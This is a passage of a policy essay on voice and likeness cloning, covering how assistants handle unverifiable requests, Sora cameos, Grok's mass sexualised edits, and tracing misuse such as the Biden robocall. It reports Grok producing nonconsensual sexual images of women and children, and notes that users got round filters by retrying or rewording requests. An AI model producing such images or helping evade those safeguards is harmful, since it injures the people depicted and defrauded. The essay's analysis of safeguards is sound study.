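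Inconvenience also stops people who lack skill or patience, which has little to do with whether they are honest. It probably stops a student who wants to humiliate a teacher this evening, but it won't stop a gang that employs a technician. It may stop a patient with weak hands as easily as the student, unless someone helps. The hospital's team in Bengaluru did the technical work in about half an hour per voice, and a charity could do the same for patients elsewhere. Open-weight models are therefore a real alternative for patients who have an institution to help them, but a much weaker one for those who don't.

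The case for withholding also depends on where a provider would put the feature. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) reports that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT by voice or dictation. If OpenAI gave them a button for cloning any voice, and one in 100,000 used it to deceive somebody, that would be 1,500 people a week, many of whom would never have looked for a cloning model. Most of the other users would hardly miss the button, and OpenAI could still serve patients through a separate route. If ElevenLabs stopped offering cloning, it would also prevent some impulsive misuse, but it would turn away patients and narrators who came to it for cloning.

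## How an AI assistant should answer a request it cannot verify

Some people who want a cloned voice will ask an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude before they look for a cloning service. Suppose a user attaches four voicemails and a wedding video and writes, "I have ALS, help me clone my voice from these files." The assistant cannot examine the user or phone their therapist, and a fraudster can send the same message with a stranger's recordings. A cloning service might catch the fraudster later, but the assistant has to reply now, based only on the message and the files.

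### One answer for everyone who sends the message

An assistant gives much the same reply to everyone who sends it the same text, so each reply is in effect a policy. The assistant can consider everyone who might plausibly send the message and choose the reply that does best across all of them, instead of guessing whether this user is lying. It would weigh benefit against harm, as a provider does when it sets up a gate.

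The wording of a request is evidence about who is likely to be asking. Many patients would send the message about ALS, but far fewer would add that the clone has to be ready tonight and that their brother mustn't find out.

The claim to be ill is evidence too, but its value depends on how many people make it falsely. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 100 patients and 400 fraudsters ask for help cloning a voice. Eighty of the patients mention their illness and 20 of the fraudsters falsely claim to be ill, so 80% of the people who make the claim are telling the truth. If word gets around that the claim works and the number of fraudsters making it rises to 200, that share falls to 29%.

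The other 20 patients asked for help without mentioning their health. An assistant that helped only people who gave a diagnosis would turn these patients away, and it would teach everyone else to disclose medical details to get help.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI publishes its instructions in the Model Spec, which it calls "our formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The October 2025 version includes examples of requests whose purpose the model cannot check (OpenAI, 2025).

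| Request | Response OpenAI wants |
|---|---|
| A shop owner asks which shoplifting methods to look out for | List common methods, without detailed instructions |
| Someone asks for the volume of a spherical bomb | Do the calculation |
| Someone asks for the same volume so that they can buy enough explosives | Refuse |
| Someone asks how to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim | Decline, and offer help with an appeal or the hospital's billing department |
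| A man describes himself and his likely vote, and asks the model to change his mind | Give general arguments for the other candidate, but no persuasion tailored to him |

The last example is the closest to voice cloning. The man wants the model to persuade him and nobody else, so he has consented. OpenAI still rules out tailored persuasion, because if consent were enough, anyone could pretend to be the person they want to manipulate. A fraudster could likewise claim that a victim's voice is their own.

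OpenAI is less concerned about the shop owner. It accepts that a thief could pose as one, but considers it impractical to withhold all knowledge someone might misuse. It calls this "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior" and responds by acting against the user's account.

In the bomb example, OpenAI considers it a mistake for the model to ask whether the user means to build one. If the intent is unclear and no other rule forbids an answer, the model should assume good intentions and help. It should never ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. Asking would do little good, since a bomb-maker can say no.

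OpenAI wants its models to give neutral facts, but not step-by-step instructions, when information has both good and harmful uses. A sympathetic reason does not make the instructions acceptable, because the rules on restricted material, such as weapon instructions and private personal data, have no exception for a good cause. The Spec's rule on synthetic speech covers the model's own voice, which must be a preset chosen by the user or developer. ChatGPT therefore shouldn't start talking in the patient's voice, but it can explain how she could get a clone.

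OpenAI also treats needless refusal as a failure. In the signature example, the model is right to withhold what the user asked for, but a bare "I can't help with that" still counts as a violation because the user had a legitimate problem the model could have helped solve.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes new guidance built around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's understanding of what people want. This guidance could help a patient who has spent months asking the assistant about her diagnosis and communication aid. A fraudster could fake that history, but doing so would take more work than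 typing one sentence.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice. The 2025 examples are therefore probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's approach, even if some of the wording has changed. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and do not teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A request from a patient with a stack of old voicemails is one such case.

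Anthropic puts more weight on explaining its reasons. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduces a long document, used in training, that sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to "generalize and apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules".

Mowshowitz draws the same contrast, describing OpenAI's principles as rules of action and the constitution as emphasising character and virtue. He thinks the October revision, if anything, widened the gap. The two companies still have much in common, since OpenAI also wants its models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

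The difference could affect how a model responds to the patient with the voicemails. Under OpenAI's rule against asking about intent, every user gets the same treatment, and outsiders can test whether the model follows the rule. A model that works from broad principles might ask a question only when something looked odd, such as the caller in the voicemails giving a different name from the user's. That is closer to what a thoughtful person would do, but it is harder to predict, and a fraudster with a moving story might be more likely to get help than a patient who asks bluntly.

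### What should change the answer

The most important consideration is how much the reply would add to what the user can already do. Explaining how instant cloning works gives a fraudster almost nothing new, because the companies that sell it advertise how it works. Advice on defeating a service's speaker verification would add much more. A patient whose voice has changed may also fail that check, but she needs to know how to contact someone who can review her case by hand.

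The assistant should also ask whether the claim, if true, would justify the request. ALS is a good reason for a user to clone their own voice but not a neighbour's, so the assistant can decline to clone the neighbour's voice without deciding whether the user is ill.

A user who lies to get help takes on much of the blame for any harm that results. We judge a pharmacist who accepted a convincing forged prescription less harshly than one who never asked for a prescription. This shift in blame is a good reason for an assistant to be generous with low-risk help, but it is a poor justification for serious risks because it doesn't protect the person whose voice a fraudster copies.

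The company that deploys the assistant may know more about its users than the assistant can. A hospital could tell the model in its instructions that a speech therapist has enrolled every user. OpenAI gives developers' instructions more authority than users' messages, so the assistant could reasonably rely on the hospital's statement. It should give less weight to a letter from the hospital that a user pastes into the chat, because OpenAI tells its models to treat quoted text and attached files as information with no authority of their own. The sentence about ALS would deserve much less trust in an app for making prank calls than in the hospital's app.

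An assistant that operates a cloning tool needs to be more careful than one that only explains cloning. OpenAI wants a model to err on the side of caution and limit irreversible harm when it is taking actions and the user's goals are unclear. Deleting a cloned voice, for example, doesn't undo the harm once a grandmother has heard a frightening message in that voice. OpenAI also tells models to consider whether a recipient is trustworthy before sending it private data, which would include a patient's voice recordings.

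According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 Spec adds that the model should not get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly. If a cloning service asks the speaker to read a passphrase aloud, an assistant following that rule could not use another speech model to produce the reading, even for a patient who really has lost her voice.

### Four requests

**Explaining voice banking.** When a user asks what voice banking is and when to start, the assistant should answer fully without asking about the user's health. It should say that the best time to record is before speech changes, and that old voicemails and videos are worth saving because some services accept them. None of this would help a fraudster. A vague or delayed answer could do lasting damage, because a newly diagnosed patient might miss the chance to record a clear voice.

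**Choosing a service before throat surgery.** A user writes that surgeons will remove her voice box in nine days and asks which voice cloning service to use. The surgery date would explain her urgency, though urgency is often a warning sign of fraud. If her story is false, the assistant has only given her a comparison of products.

The assistant does need to ask about her language, her devices and the present state of her voice, because these determine which services will work. OpenAI's rule concerns questions that decide whether to refuse, so it allows questions that improve the answer.

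With nine days left, she doesn't have time for a service that needs weeks of recording sessions. The assistant could suggest that she record herself today in a quiet room, play the recording back to check it, and keep the original files whichever service she picks. If she speaks English and has a recent iPhone, she could also make an Apple voice from ten phrases. She should ask the surgical team for a speech therapist straight away, and the assistant can draft the message. The assistant should warn her that some charity schemes accept only people whose speech has already changed, so she shouldn't wait for approval before recording.

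**Cloning a dead parent's voice from voicemail.** A user says he has three voicemails from his late father and wants to clone the voice to read a bedtime story to the grandchildren. If the father is dead, he cannot consent, and the assistant cannot verify that he is dead. If he is alive, the clone could be used to get past voice recognition at his bank.

OpenAI lets its models translate or reformat restricted or sensitive material that a user supplies, because it assumes the user has a right to it. For example, the model can turn an alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers. But this permission covers only what is already in the user's material. A clone of the father's voice would say things he never said, so the voicemails are not enough to justify making one.

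An assistant that can only talk should tell the son that services requiring a live statement will refuse, and that a service accepting a ticked box has not established that the family has any right to the voice. It can help him back up the voicemails before a phone company deletes them, and ask whether his father left any wishes and how the rest of the family feels. OpenAI wants the model to help users reflect without treating its own prediction of their eventual view as their decision, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes from the new Spec. The son should decide for himself whether a clone would comfort the children.

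An assistant with a cloning tool should not make this clone based on the message alone. It should refer him to a provider whose staff can look at a death certificate, compare the voicemails with a family video and contact another relative. If no provider offers that, the assistant should tell him. Going without the clone would be a real loss to him, though he would still have the voicemails.

A user asks for a 20-second script in which his sister begs their mother to send $4,000 tonight. He plans to have a voice tool read it in his sister's voice. The assistant should decline, because nearly everyone who would send this exact request means to deceive someone, and the few who don't can manage without the script. Refusing protects the mother only a little, since the script is easy to write without the assistant.

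If the sister really is stranded and has agreed to all of it, the assistant can help her brother write to their mother in his own name and include a number she can call to check. If the user instead trains bank staff to spot fraud, the assistant can describe how such calls work and write an exercise with invented people. The assistant can offer either kind of help without imitating the sister or asking the user to prove anything.

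A fraudster can avoid this refusal by not mentioning the voice cloning. If he asks only for a short message from a daughter who has lost her wallet abroad, the assistant will probably write it, and it should, because travellers do lose their wallets. OpenAI acknowledges that scams are hard to address through the model's behaviour, because they depend on how someone uses the text afterwards, and it handles them mainly at the level of the whole system. An assistant that also operates the cloning tool can detect this kind of fraud more easily, because it receives both the script and the voice.

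### When to send the user to someone who can check

The assistant should help the patient with four voicemails and a wedding video with everything short of making the clone, then refer her to a therapist or charity. If her recordings are all she has, the assistant can't confirm whose voice they contain, but a therapist or charity can.

The assistant can first pick out the clearest passages and note where a second person is talking. It can also find a charity that covers her country and condition, fill in the form from what she has already told it, and draft the email asking for a doctor's letter. These chores are tiring for someone with weak hands, so doing them makes the check easier for a patient to pass. It doesn't make the check any weaker, because a fraudster still has to produce a doctor's letter.

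When the assistant refers a user who can no longer speak to a voice-cloning service, it should name one that takes old recordings, works in her language, and has someone who reviews exceptions. A service that requires her to read a sentence aloud will refuse her, so sending her there is effectively a refusal. If the service only requires her to tick a box, nobody will have verified her request.

If the user can still speak, a referral may not need to involve a charity. The assistant can point her to a service that checks a live reading, and explain what she will need to read and why.

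### The cost of doubt and the cost of belief

Doubting an ill person harms her even if she eventually gets her voice clone. A woman whose speech is failing may already have had strangers take her for drunk or slow, and an assistant that asks her to prove she is ill becomes one more listener who doubts her. Answering is also harder for her than for a liar, because she may have to type each letter with her eyes, while he can paste in a made-up medical history.

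On the other hand, an assistant that acts on every claim has no safeguard. If a sentence is enough to lift a restriction, people will share that sentence and the restriction will stop working. The interests of the stranger whose voice is in the files also matter, and unlike the patient, he isn't in the conversation to defend them.

The assistant can partly meet both concerns by taking the patient at her word in how it talks to her while still limiting what it does. It can discuss her illness, her options and her deadline without hinting that she might be lying. When it reaches the step that could hurt someone else, it can say that it has no way to check whose voice is in a recording, for her or anyone else. A bank clerk likewise avoids insulting customers by asking all of them for identification, not only those he finds suspicious. The patient still has to wait for the check, and even a short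 wait may be too long if she has only days to live.

The companies' published instructions do not show how their models behave. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the constitution. To measure a model's behavior, a tester could send each request in several versions and count how often the model helps with each version: with no explanation, with a claim to be ill, with a claim to be a speech therapist, and with a detail that makes the claim implausible.

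Suppose a model explained voice banking to 95% of users who mentioned ALS but only 60% of those who didn't. It would be refusing people needlessly, since nobody should need a diagnosis to get that explanation. If it also agreed to clone an uploaded voice for 95% of users who mentioned ALS and 10% of those who didn't, people could usually get a voice cloned just by claiming a connection to ALS. A single refusal rate averaged over both requests would hide these two faults, which need opposite corrections. The tester would also have to read the replies, because a model can respond without helping, for example by only telling a patient with nine days left to consult a professional.

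## Consent and refusal in products that copy faces

Products that copy a person's appearance raise the same problem as voice cloning, and two of them have handled it in opposite ways. OpenAI's Sora app, launched in September 2025, required people to enrol before anyone could put them in a video, and let them see and delete the results. Three months later, xAI's chatbot Grok edited photographs of women and children for anyone who asked on the social network X. Sora had many of the same difficulties with consent as voice cloning services. Screening Grok's users would have helped little, because hardly anybody had a good reason to request the images it was producing.

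### How Sora's cameos worked

Sora was a feed of short AI-generated videos. Its main attraction was the "cameo", a reusable copy of a user's face, body and voice that the app could insert into any scene someone described. OpenAI later renamed cameos "characters" after losing a court case to a company called Cameo, according to iAfrica.

To enrol, a user looked into the phone's camera, moved their head around and read out three numbers from the screen, according to a Wall Street Journal columnist's article carried by To Vima. Like xAI's passphrase, the numbers made it harder to enrol a stranger from an old clip, but reading them out did not express consent. Someone who had opened the app and chosen to make a cameo would at least know what the recording was for.

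The user then decided whether to keep the cameo private, share it with friends or open it to everyone on Sora, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) explained. In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), OpenAI promised that people could withdraw access at any time. They could also see and delete any video that included them, even other users' unpublished drafts. A voice actor whose former client holds the account has none of these controls. OpenAI could offer them because people made the videos inside its app, but it had no control over copies that had already left the app.

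At launch, the Sora app was supposed to block videos of any real person who had not enrolled, and it restricted uploads of realistic photographs of people, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025).

### What went wrong

People who opened their Sora cameos to strangers agreed to be copied without knowing what their copies would be shown doing. 9to5Mac reported that they initially had almost no control over this. In October 2025 OpenAI let them block political content, ban particular words and set rules for how their copies looked, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI brings more control to Sora*.

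Bans like these work only if the person can foresee the misuse. An account on the programmer Simon Willison's blog describes a Sora profile made up entirely of videos of women with big, pregnant bellies, which the writer recognised as fetish content. Willison said the problem seemed intractable because there are too many fetishes for a classifier to catch. OpenAI later added a stricter setting that limited major changes to a person's appearance and kept them out of embarrassing situations. This was a better approach here because the cameo's owner didn't have to think of pregnancy in advance.

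Some public figures appeared without enrolling. Users generated the voice and likeness of the actor Bryan Cranston, although OpenAI's policy had required performers to opt in from the start. In a joint statement on October 20, published by the actors' union SAG-AFTRA (2025), OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its protections. Checking consent at enrolment does little to protect a famous actor if the model can produce a recognisable likeness without an enrolment or upload.

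The Journal's columnist found that OpenAI's Sora blocked Taylor Swift and other living celebrities but allowed dead public figures, including Tupac Shakur, Albert Einstein and John F. Kennedy. WBHM's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after ‘disrespectful depictions’* reported that users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store and speeding away from police. OpenAI blocked videos of him on October 16, after his estate complained. CP24's *OpenAI’s Sora bans Martin Luther King Jr. deepfakes after his family complained* (2025) quotes the company as saying that there are "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures", but that estates can ask for a person's removal.

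A living person therefore had to opt in, while a dead person's representatives had to opt out. One argument for this is that a history teacher who wants Lincoln in a lesson has nobody to ask. But opting out only helps the dead if someone is watching on their behalf. King's estate can get a company's attention within three weeks, but most families have no comparable organization.

By March 2026 OpenAI had also loosened its rule on photographs. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users could upload pictures of family and friends after attesting that everyone shown had consented. For these videos, OpenAI had gone back from requiring proof of consent to accepting the user's word. To compensate, it limited what the videos could show more strictly than it did for cameos, and more strictly still if a child appeared. This was a reasonable trade for a birthday video, but a son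 with a photograph of his late father could not truthfully have attested to consent, since his father could no longer give it.

OpenAI's filters mattered more once it relied on a ticked box. Before launch, the company had tested them with thousands of prompts designed to defeat them. For sexual content that used a person's likeness, the filters blocked 98.4% of unsafe videos and passed 97.6% of harmless ones. Those are good figures for a single attempt, but if each attempt independently had a 1.6% chance of getting through, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. A provider therefore also has to notice repeated attempts and close the account.

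OpenAI announced Sora's closure on March 24, a day after publishing those rules. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributed the decision to a shortage of computing power, so the closure isn't evidence that consent-based cameos had failed. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the app and website closed on April 26, developers were to lose access on September 24, and the company will permanently delete users' data after any final export period.

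Cameos were therefore no longer available in late 2026, though the model may return. *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026) summarises an October report by The Information that OpenAI was negotiating to hand Sora to a start-up. The start-up's founders, who include the producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sora's former research lead, Bill Peebles, want to build a professional film tool. The two sides had not settled terms, and it was unclear whether the start-up would get the model's weights. A film studio would probably handle consent through its contracts with actors, as it does for dubbing.

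### Consent videos for business avatars

A business avatar is a synthetic presenter, modelled on a real person, that reads out the customer's script. Companies use these avatars for training videos and product announcements. For avatars made from a photograph, Microsoft requires a consent video and sets up the avatar manually, as one of its moderators told Amrutha M. This is in addition to the approval it requires for custom voices. Synthesia and HeyGen, which also sell business avatars, ask for recorded consent from the person they copy too.

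A consent video is better evidence than a spoken consent statement because it records the face, the voice and the words together. A reviewer can compare all of them with the footage the customer wants to use. A video could also work for some people whom a voice check excludes. A deaf person could give the statement in sign language, and someone who has lost their speech could hold up a written one, if the provider accepted it.

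After enrolment, avatar makers give people less control over their likeness than Sora does. An employee who records a consent video for her company's avatar still has the same problem as voice actors. The company writes the scripts and normally controls the account, and she may not see what her avatar says until her colleagues do. A provider could give her a login that shows every video and lets her suspend the avatar, as Sora does. Her employer might object to paying for an avatar that she can suspend, but it already runs a similar risk with human presenters, who can quit.

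### Grok's edited photographs

Grok has a public account on X, where people can ask it to alter photographs. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and children, put them in bikinis and pose them sexually, and the account posted the results publicly. Interest rose sharply on December 31, when Elon Musk, who controls both xAI and X, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports more than 4.4 million Grok images in the nine days beginning that day, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine.

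Several groups estimated what share of this was sexual. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to sort the images and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had earlier audited voice cloning tools, drew a random sample. The research group AI Forensics published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) on January 5, while the flood continued. The Guardian reported that a PhD researcher at Trinity College Dublin looked at the requests instead of the images.

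| Who measured it | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images | At least 41% were sexualised images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 images | 65% were sexualised; 101 images sexualised children |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 images | 53% contained people in minimal clothing |
| Trinity College Dublin researcher | About 500 posts | Nearly three-quarters asked for nonconsensual images of real women or minors |

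The first two results imply at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, and about three million of men, women or children. The Center also estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000 sexualised images of children. That estimate is based on 101 images, so the true figure could be between about 19,000 and 28,000 from sampling error alone.

None of the image counts measures how many people had consented. Particle News' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the Center did not analyse the original photographs or the prompts. Some of the three million images may show adults who wanted pictures of themselves, or people who don't exist. The Dublin study examined what users asked for, so it is much closer to a measurement of misuse than anything available for voice cloning. If its sample was representative, misuse outnumbered legitimate use on this account.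 But the study covers only about 500 public posts, so its results can't be generalized to all image editing, let alone to voices.

Tools for making such images existed long before Grok. MrDeepfakes hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to research that Conger and colleagues cite. Grok was free and public and already had a huge audience, and its output rose about fourteenfold after Musk's post. This supports the idea that many people who would not go looking for such a tool will misuse one they come across. Musk's publicity must also account for some of the rise.

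### Restrictions and investigations

On January 8, X limited Grok's image creation on the platform to customers who paid for certain premium features. The number of images fell significantly, but paying for a subscription doesn't show that the woman in the photograph consented. On January 14, X announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing. These applied to paying customers too, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to Crowell & Moring's *UK Regulators Move to Curb AI Nudification Tools*.

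The new rule had gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The rule also didn't cover Grok's own app and website, where users could keep generating sexual content in private, without the public posts that had let researchers and victims see what was happening.

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on January 12, and the European Commission opened its own on January 26. In October, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) narrowed the British case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom dropped the part about protecting children from pornography for now, after X fixed a separate fault in its age checks. By then, Ofcom had made no finding on whether X broke the law. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying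 worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The European Union changed its law before Ofcom finished its case. An amendment to the EU's AI Act came into force on July 27, 2026, and its ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate imagery applies from December 2, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act’s Clock and Bans Nudification Tools*. Under the ban, companies may not sell an AI system made for this purpose or one that lacks reasonable safety measures against it, and customers may not use a system to make such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The rule on safety measures matters most for Grok, a general chatbot rather than a purpose-built "nudifier".

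According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, the ban covers images, video and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activities without consent. It could therefore cover a sexual recording in a cloned voice, which would help the voice actor whose game characters people turned into pornography. It might not cover much of what Grok produced in January, because images of women in bikinis don't show intimate parts. X's rule against revealing clothing was broader in that respect.

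### Why there is nobody to let through a gate

Limiting voice cloning to approved users can be worthwhile because patients and narrators are among the people who ask for it. It is hard to name anyone who needs a sexualised picture of a real person who hasn't agreed to it. A swimwear shop can ask its models for consent. A patient who wants to preview breast reconstruction would be using a picture of herself. Researchers who train detectors can recruit adult volunteers, and a satirist can mock a politician in other ways. If access benefits none of the people approved, refusing everyone is better than an approval process that lets even one misuser through.

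A mass-market chatbot should probably refuse to make such pictures even for adults who want them of themselves, rather than check their consent as Sora did. Suppose three in four requests are misuse, as the Dublin sample suggests, and a consent check admits 90% of legitimate requests and 5% of the rest. By the earlier formula, the check beats refusal only if an average misuse does less than six times as much harm as a legitimate picture does good. Someone who wants a picture of herself in a bikini can put one on and take it. The harm to a woman whose colleagues are passing round a fake is surely more than six times the value of saving that trouble. An adult performer with a business built on such images has a better case, but a specialist service could serve her instead. Consent is no defence for making such images of children.

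Refusing to undress people in images is also easier than refusing harmful uses of a voice. The harm is clear from a request to remove a woman's clothes, whereas a request to voice "Mum, it's me, can you call me back?" could come from a patient or a fraudster. A provider can refuse requests to undress people and keep the rest of its image editor, so families can still use it to restore old photographs.

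Developers still have to set a limit on what they refuse, and users can request images just short of it, as they did with leotards on Grok. A stricter filter will sometimes reject a harmless holiday photograph from the beach. That is a nuisance, but the owner can usually crop the photograph or use other software.

### YouTube's search for copies

Refusal by one provider doesn't remove images and videos that people made elsewhere. YouTube's likeness detection searches for these after they are uploaded. A person enrols by giving YouTube a reference for their likeness, then reviews the matches YouTube finds and asks for removal. In September 2026 YouTube added voice to the search. Macdonald (2026), in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*, describes voice as an extra layer to make matches more accurate. If YouTube uses voice only in that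 way, the search might miss a clip that combines a cloned voice with pictures of something else.

The system leaves the decision to the person who knows most about consent. Software can find a synthetic copy of a narrator, but she knows whether she licensed it to a publisher. The system can also help people whose likeness was copied with an open-weight model or a product from a company with no safeguards, because YouTube doesn't need to know which tool made the video.

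But the person copied has to review and report the copies. Bree Smith, a former television meteorologist in Nashville, tracked about 70 fake Facebook accounts that used her identity, some of them offering sexual images for money. A monitoring company then found thousands more fake pictures and videos, according to the Journal's column. Checking 3,000 items at two minutes each would take Smith 100 hours. A search tool would have saved her from finding them one by one, but someone would still have to look at each degrading picture to report it.

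To use the search, people who are worried about misuse of their face and voice must also hand over biometric data on both. Someone who distrusts the platform has to choose between that and searching by hand. The search covers only YouTube, so it can't find a phone call made with a cloned voice or a picture that classmates share in a private chat.

### How faces differ from voices

A misuser needs even less material to copy a face than a voice. One photograph is enough for a sexualised edit, while commercial voice cloning tools generally require at least ten seconds of speech. Most people also appear online in more photographs than recordings, and friends or employers often post the photographs. Platformer's *OpenAI launches a social network* reports that Sora copied its reviewer's face and body well after a few seconds of enrolment, but that the voice only occasionally sounded like him.

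An honest person can prove that a face is theirs more easily than a voice. Passports carry a photograph but no voice sample, so a reviewer can compare an applicant on a video call with an official document. A patient who has lost her speech and has only old recordings has no document that shows what she used to sound like, but she can usually still take part in a face check. Disease and surgery can change a face too. Live face-swapping software can also imitate one, so a face check needs the same protection against fakes as a voice check.

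Cloned voices and fake nudes also do different kinds of harm. A scam call with a cloned voice works by deceiving the listener, so a warning that the voice is synthetic would defeat the scam. A fake nude humiliates the person in it even if everyone knows it is fake, so a label or watermark does little to help her. In a 2024 survey cited by the Journal, 15% of American high-school students said they had heard of such images of their classmates. Voice clones can humiliate people in this way too, as the voice actors found, but doctored photographs have no close equivalent to telephone fraud.

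No large group needs a copied face the way patients who have lost their speech need a copied voice, either. Actors, presenters and people making videos of their friends get real value from these products, and an actor who wants to play his younger self has few substitutes, but most of the others can still stand in front of a camera. A patient who can no longer speak cannot make a new recording, so a provider usually does much more damage by wrongly refusing her a voice than by wrongly refusing a customer an avatar.

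## Tracing misuse and deciding who is liable

A provider that doesn't want to turn patients away can admit everyone, keep records of what users make, and ban or report those who misuse the service. Sarah Ezekiel could sign up easily, because nobody would ask her to read a sentence aloud. But the provider can act only after someone has misused a clone, and often only after a victim has complained.

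Tracing can still prevent harm if it deters some misusers, or if the provider bans others before their next fraud. In the earlier example, with 20 patients and 980 misusers, open access scored −780. Tracing would have to prevent about 80% of the misusers' harm for open access to beat refusal, and about 93% for it to match the better gate. That is a lot to expect when many fraudsters live abroad or use stolen accounts.

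The result is different for a service that mostly serves creators. Suppose 600 of 1,000 applicants are narrators and film-makers who each gain one unit, and the other 400 misuse the service and each do one unit of harm. Open access would produce a net benefit of 200 units even without tracing, though the better gate would produce 520.

### What the records can show

| Record | What it can show | Who can read it | After a phone call |
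|---|---|---|---|
| Account log | Which account made the audio, and often whose card paid | The provider, and police who ask for it | Intact, if someone can match the call to an entry |
| Watermark (an inaudible signal in the audio) | Which company's software made it | Anyone with the right detector | May survive, depending on the design |
| Signed metadata | Where the file came from and whether anyone has altered it | Anyone with suitable software | Lost |
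| Detector | How likely the speech is to be synthetic, and sometimes which tool made it | Anyone with access to the detector | Less reliable |

The provider's log is the most useful record because it leads to a customer, but an investigator with a recording of a scam call still has to find the matching entry. A bad phone line may distort the audio too much to match by sound, though the words can usually still be understood. If the provider stores the text that customers type, it can search for a sentence from the call.

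This means keeping everything that customers type. A podcaster's scripts will be public anyway, but for a patient who uses a communication aid, the log is a transcript of nearly everything she says, including to her doctor and her husband. The provider could delete the text after a few months, but then someone who discovered a clone of their voice a year later might never learn who made it.

Companies can also look for abuse before anyone complains. ElevenLabs says it does this and refers crimes to the police. In January 2024 its chief executive said that 99% of the uses it saw were "in a positive realm". At that time five of its 40 staff handled moderation, and its platform had generated more than 100 years of audio in twelve months. If 1% of that audio had been misuse, listening to it would have taken all five moderators most of a working year, in addition to the time needed to find it.

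Signed metadata is a statement of origin stored in the audio file, with a cryptographic signature that reveals tampering. ElevenLabs uses the C2PA standard for this. A phone call transmits the sound but not the file, so the metadata is lost. Anyone can also remove it by re-recording the clip. Missing metadata doesn't show whether a recording is genuine, because most genuine recordings have none.

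A watermark is part of the sound, so it can in principle survive a phone call. But ordinary phone lines cut off frequencies above about 4 kHz, which would remove any part of the watermark hidden there, and compression can damage the rest. Kyutai found that its own compression software removed every watermark it tried, which suggests that a provider should test whether its watermark survives a call before relying on it.

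In her April 2026 letter to ElevenLabs, published by the Joint Economic Committee, Senator Hassan asked whether the public can detect the company's marks and whether police get more information than the public. There is a good reason to give police more, because if anyone can use the detector, someone misusing a cloned voice can keep altering a clip and retesting it until the detector no longer finds the mark.

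Detection is the only one of these methods that could work on clips from an open-weight model, because it needs no cooperation from whoever made the audio. But detectors' error rates matter more after release than in a consent check, because most of the audio they examine is real. The best of the eight detectors that Sharma and Wang tested in 2026 had an equal error rate of about 29%. If 100 of 10,000 voicemails contained cloned speech, that detector would flag 71 of the clones and 2,871 genuine voicemails, so only about 2% of the flagged voicemails would be clones. With the 1.5% error rate that Teffic-Audio reported on more familiar material, the share would rise to about 40%.

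Even a perfect detector would show only that a voice is synthetic, so it would also flag a patient who phones her bank using a clone of her own voice.

### The Biden robocall

The fake Biden call to New Hampshire voters in January 2024 is the best test of tracing so far, because investigators later published the evidence. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the FCC, the federal regulator of phone calls, describes the sequence of events.

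On Saturday, January 20, the political consultant Steve Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans magician. The magician cloned Biden's voice with ElevenLabs and, for $150, sent back two versions of the clip little more than an hour later. The cloned voice used Biden's catchphrase, "What a bunch of malarkey", and told Democrats to save their vote for November.

Kramer hired a calling company, Voice Broadcasting, and told it to display the phone number of a former state Democratic Party chair who was urging voters to write in Biden's name. On Sunday evening the company placed 9,581 calls in about an hour. Confused voters called the number back, and the former chair spent that night and the next day trying to correct the misinformation before Tuesday's vote.

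Pindrop, which sells voice-fraud detection, identified the software from a recording of the call. *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall* (Balasubramaniyan, 2024) describes how the company removed silence and noise, divided the 39-second clip into 155 quarter-second slices, and compared it with the output of 122 speech systems. Pindrop found a 99% likelihood that the clip came from ElevenLabs or a system with similar components. It then ran the audio through ElevenLabs' own public classifier, which gave an 84% likelihood that ElevenLabs had generated it.

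When reporters first ran the same classifier on a copy of the recording from the state attorney general's office, it put the likelihood that the audio came from ElevenLabs at 2% (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024, *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs … to ban account*). The figure reached 84% only when they used the version that Pindrop had cleaned. A moderator on ElevenLabs' support forum said the tool could not recognise the company's audio without the raw file, which no voter would have had.

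The magician later said he had used ElevenLabs, so Pindrop was right. But one correct answer doesn't show how often the method would name the wrong company.

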